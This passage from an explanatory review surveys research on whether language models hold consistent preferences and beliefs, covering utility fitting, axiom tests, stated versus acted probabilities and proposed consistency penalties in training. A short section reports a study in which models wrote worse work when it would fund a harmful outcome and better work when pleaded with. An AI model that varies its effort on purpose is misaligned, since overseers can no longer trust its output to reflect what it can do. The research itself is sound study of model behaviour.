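Reasoning before answering usually helped, though not for GLM-4.5. Larger models didn't reliably do better, since GPT-5.4 Mini outperformed the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, models passed 89% of the time on outcomes about life and species, but only 39% of the time on those about personal freedom.

These percentages are hard to interpret as an overall measure of coherence. One small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, even though the models' choices usually moved in the right direction. A model whose choices did not respond to the improvements would pass every time, and the choices of Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, changed relatively little between versions. Still, a model that prefers the improved A to A, yet chooses it less often against B, does not have a single stable ranking. Mazeika and colleagues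 may have found few cycles because outcomes picked at random from 500 are mostly far apart.

### Asking for prices

Developers also ask language models to estimate a user's preferences, then build a utility function from the answers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) checked whether one utility function could fit such answers. They gave six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, a description of what someone wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room.

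Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another. These estimates imply that the user would prefer the second room until it cost $60 more than the first. Ford and colleagues asked models for such differences directly and compared the answers with the differences implied by the separate estimates. Depending on the model, the two disagreed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the two methods clearly favoured different options.

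Even the best-fitting utilities were typically off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever option they take, which is more plausible for a flight than for a year's rent. Ford and colleagues didn't test people, who are also inconsistent about prices, so we can't tell whether the models did worse. But a booking system built this way may make different recommendations depending on which question the engineer asked.

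### Testing the four axioms separately

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote a test for each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

| Axiom | Example of a test | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | Refusing to compare, or an answer that depends on the order |
| Transitivity | Three moral options, compared in pairs | A cycle |
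| Continuity | A sure $20 or a gamble on $30 and $10, at 21 different probabilities | Switching between them more than once |
| Independence | Two options, before and after mixing each with the same third option | A reversed preference |

Many models violated the axioms. Across model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering complied more often. Prompting a model to act frightened or angry made it slightly less consistent.

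Some of these tests are weaker than their names suggest. The continuity test measures whether a model prefers better chances. A model that refuses all risk would switch only once, so it would pass the test while violating continuity. Tak and colleagues also told the models to maximise their monetary gain in the continuity and independence tests. In one independence question, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. Anyone who prefers more money would choose the first, including people who fail the Allais test. A good score is therefore mostly evidence that a model can follow an instruction and compare gambles correctly.

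### Stated beliefs and decisions

A model may also give one probability when asked and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition, then showed it the same patient in a separate conversation and asked for a decision.

Once we know a rational agent's actual belief about whether a patient is ill, its diagnosis shouldn't help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% probability of having a condition, but diagnoses it in only twenty. If those twenty turn out to have the condition more often than the other eighty, the model was using information that its stated probability left out.

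All four models failed this test on all four tasks. Yamin and colleagues measured the size of the failure by how much adding the decision improved a prediction based on the stated probability. It reduced error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning. They also tested whether decisions moved in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. Only Llama clearly failed this second test, and only on one task.

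These tests allow the model to have almost any utility function and to choose partly at random. But the utility of a decision may depend only on the decision and on whether the patient is ill, not on the rest of the patient's record. Yamin and colleagues point out that without this restriction, any behaviour would be trivially rational. Shah's construction gives the same result by letting utility depend on histories instead of medical records.

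*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a closer match when models decided which contracts to accept. Their choices approximately maximised expected utility, given their own estimates of their chances of success. The fitted utility rose with profit in every case.

Stated probabilities can also satisfy one requirement and fail another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. But on questions about how a probability should change as a cause gets stronger, its answers moved in the wrong direction 29% of the time.

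### Preferences that don't motivate

The largest models in Mazeika and colleagues' study also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether such preferences affect how well a model works.

The researchers fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. Other language models judged the work without seeing the promise.

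The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though the models could vary their effort and the judges could see the difference. Adding a plea to try hard produced the better work 77% of the time, and promising to fund something harmful made the work worse.

A utility function can therefore summarise a model's choices very well even if the preferences it describes don't lead the model to write a better essay. The models might still act on these preferences when they choose between actions, which is closer to what the original questions measured. An engineer who wants to predict what a model will do as an agent has to test it on agentic tasks.

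### Penalising inconsistency in training

In February 2026, Andrews proposed using tests like these in training. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers, and add a penalty when the answers don't fit any utility function or set of probabilities. This method doesn't require anyone to label the answers as good or bad.

The simplest penalty is based on Bruno de Finetti's Dutch book theorem. It is the largest loss a bettor can guarantee for the model by betting against its stated probabilities, with the total stake limited to 1. The penalty is zero if and only if those probabilities obey the laws of probability.

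Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.6 to no rain. It should then be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it rains, and 30 cents for a ticket worth 50 cents if it doesn't. It pays 60 cents in total and gets 50 cents back whatever the weather. The two stakes add up to a dollar, so the model loses 10 cents per dollar staked, and no other set of bets guarantees a larger loss per dollar.

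Consistent probabilities incur no penalty, however wrong they are. The model can remove the penalty by changing its answers to 0.6 and 0.4, but also by changing them to 0.4 and 0.6, or by giving rain a probability of 0.99 and no rain 0.01 during a drought. A model trained on this penalty alone could learn to answer 0.5 to both questions in every such pair, so developers would still need to reward accuracy separately.

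For choices from budgets, the penalty is 1 minus Afriat's efficiency index, which is 0.2 for the model that bought apples and loaves. This penalty is also easy to avoid. A model that always spends half its money on each good never incurs it, because that rule maximises the product of the quantities bought.

Another penalty tests beliefs and utilities together, using a 2015 theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay $1 if it rains and others that pay $1 if it stays dry. When its budget is small and rain tickets cost more, it buys more rain tickets than dry ones. When its budget is much larger and dry tickets cost more, it buys more dry tickets. These choices can pass Afriat's test, because the model couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets with the first budget. But a buyer who is cautious or neutral about risk would buy more of the more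 expensive ticket only if they thought it was more likely to pay. The first choice therefore implies that rain is more likely than dry weather, and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of beliefs fits both.

Because these theorems are exact, a model that passes a test based on them can't fail any other test of the same kind of rationality on the same answers. A test that checks only a few consequences of the axioms might miss a violation.

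Andrews proposes these penalties but reports no training run that uses them. In related work, Chandak and co-authors found in 2025 that training models to forecast real events made their probabilities harder to exploit, even though the training didn't reward consistency. In 2026, Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model on artificial purchases that satisfied Afriat's condition, and it became much better at predicting what consumers would buy. Neither experiment tested the effect of penalising a language model's own inconsistencies.

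Andrews says that the penalties can't make a model's beliefs or goals good. The choice of axioms also matters. The Echenique–Saito penalty would discourage a model from preferring known risks to unknown ones, a preference that a developer might want in a system that faces real uncertainty. It would also count some choices as inconsistent if money is worth more to the model in one kind of weather than in another. Andrews points to other theorems that allow for these preferences. A developer who wanted an agent with no preference between short and long runs would have to avoid penalising the gaps in preference that she had trained into it.

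Finally, Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, and testing consistency only within that role, where different descriptions of the same problem should still get the same answer. A model could then give rain a probability of 30% as a forecaster and 10% as the manager of an ice cream shop without penalty. That seems right if the shop manager is a character in a story. But a company that uses the same model to forecast floods and to choose its delivery routes should put both kinds of question in the same batch.
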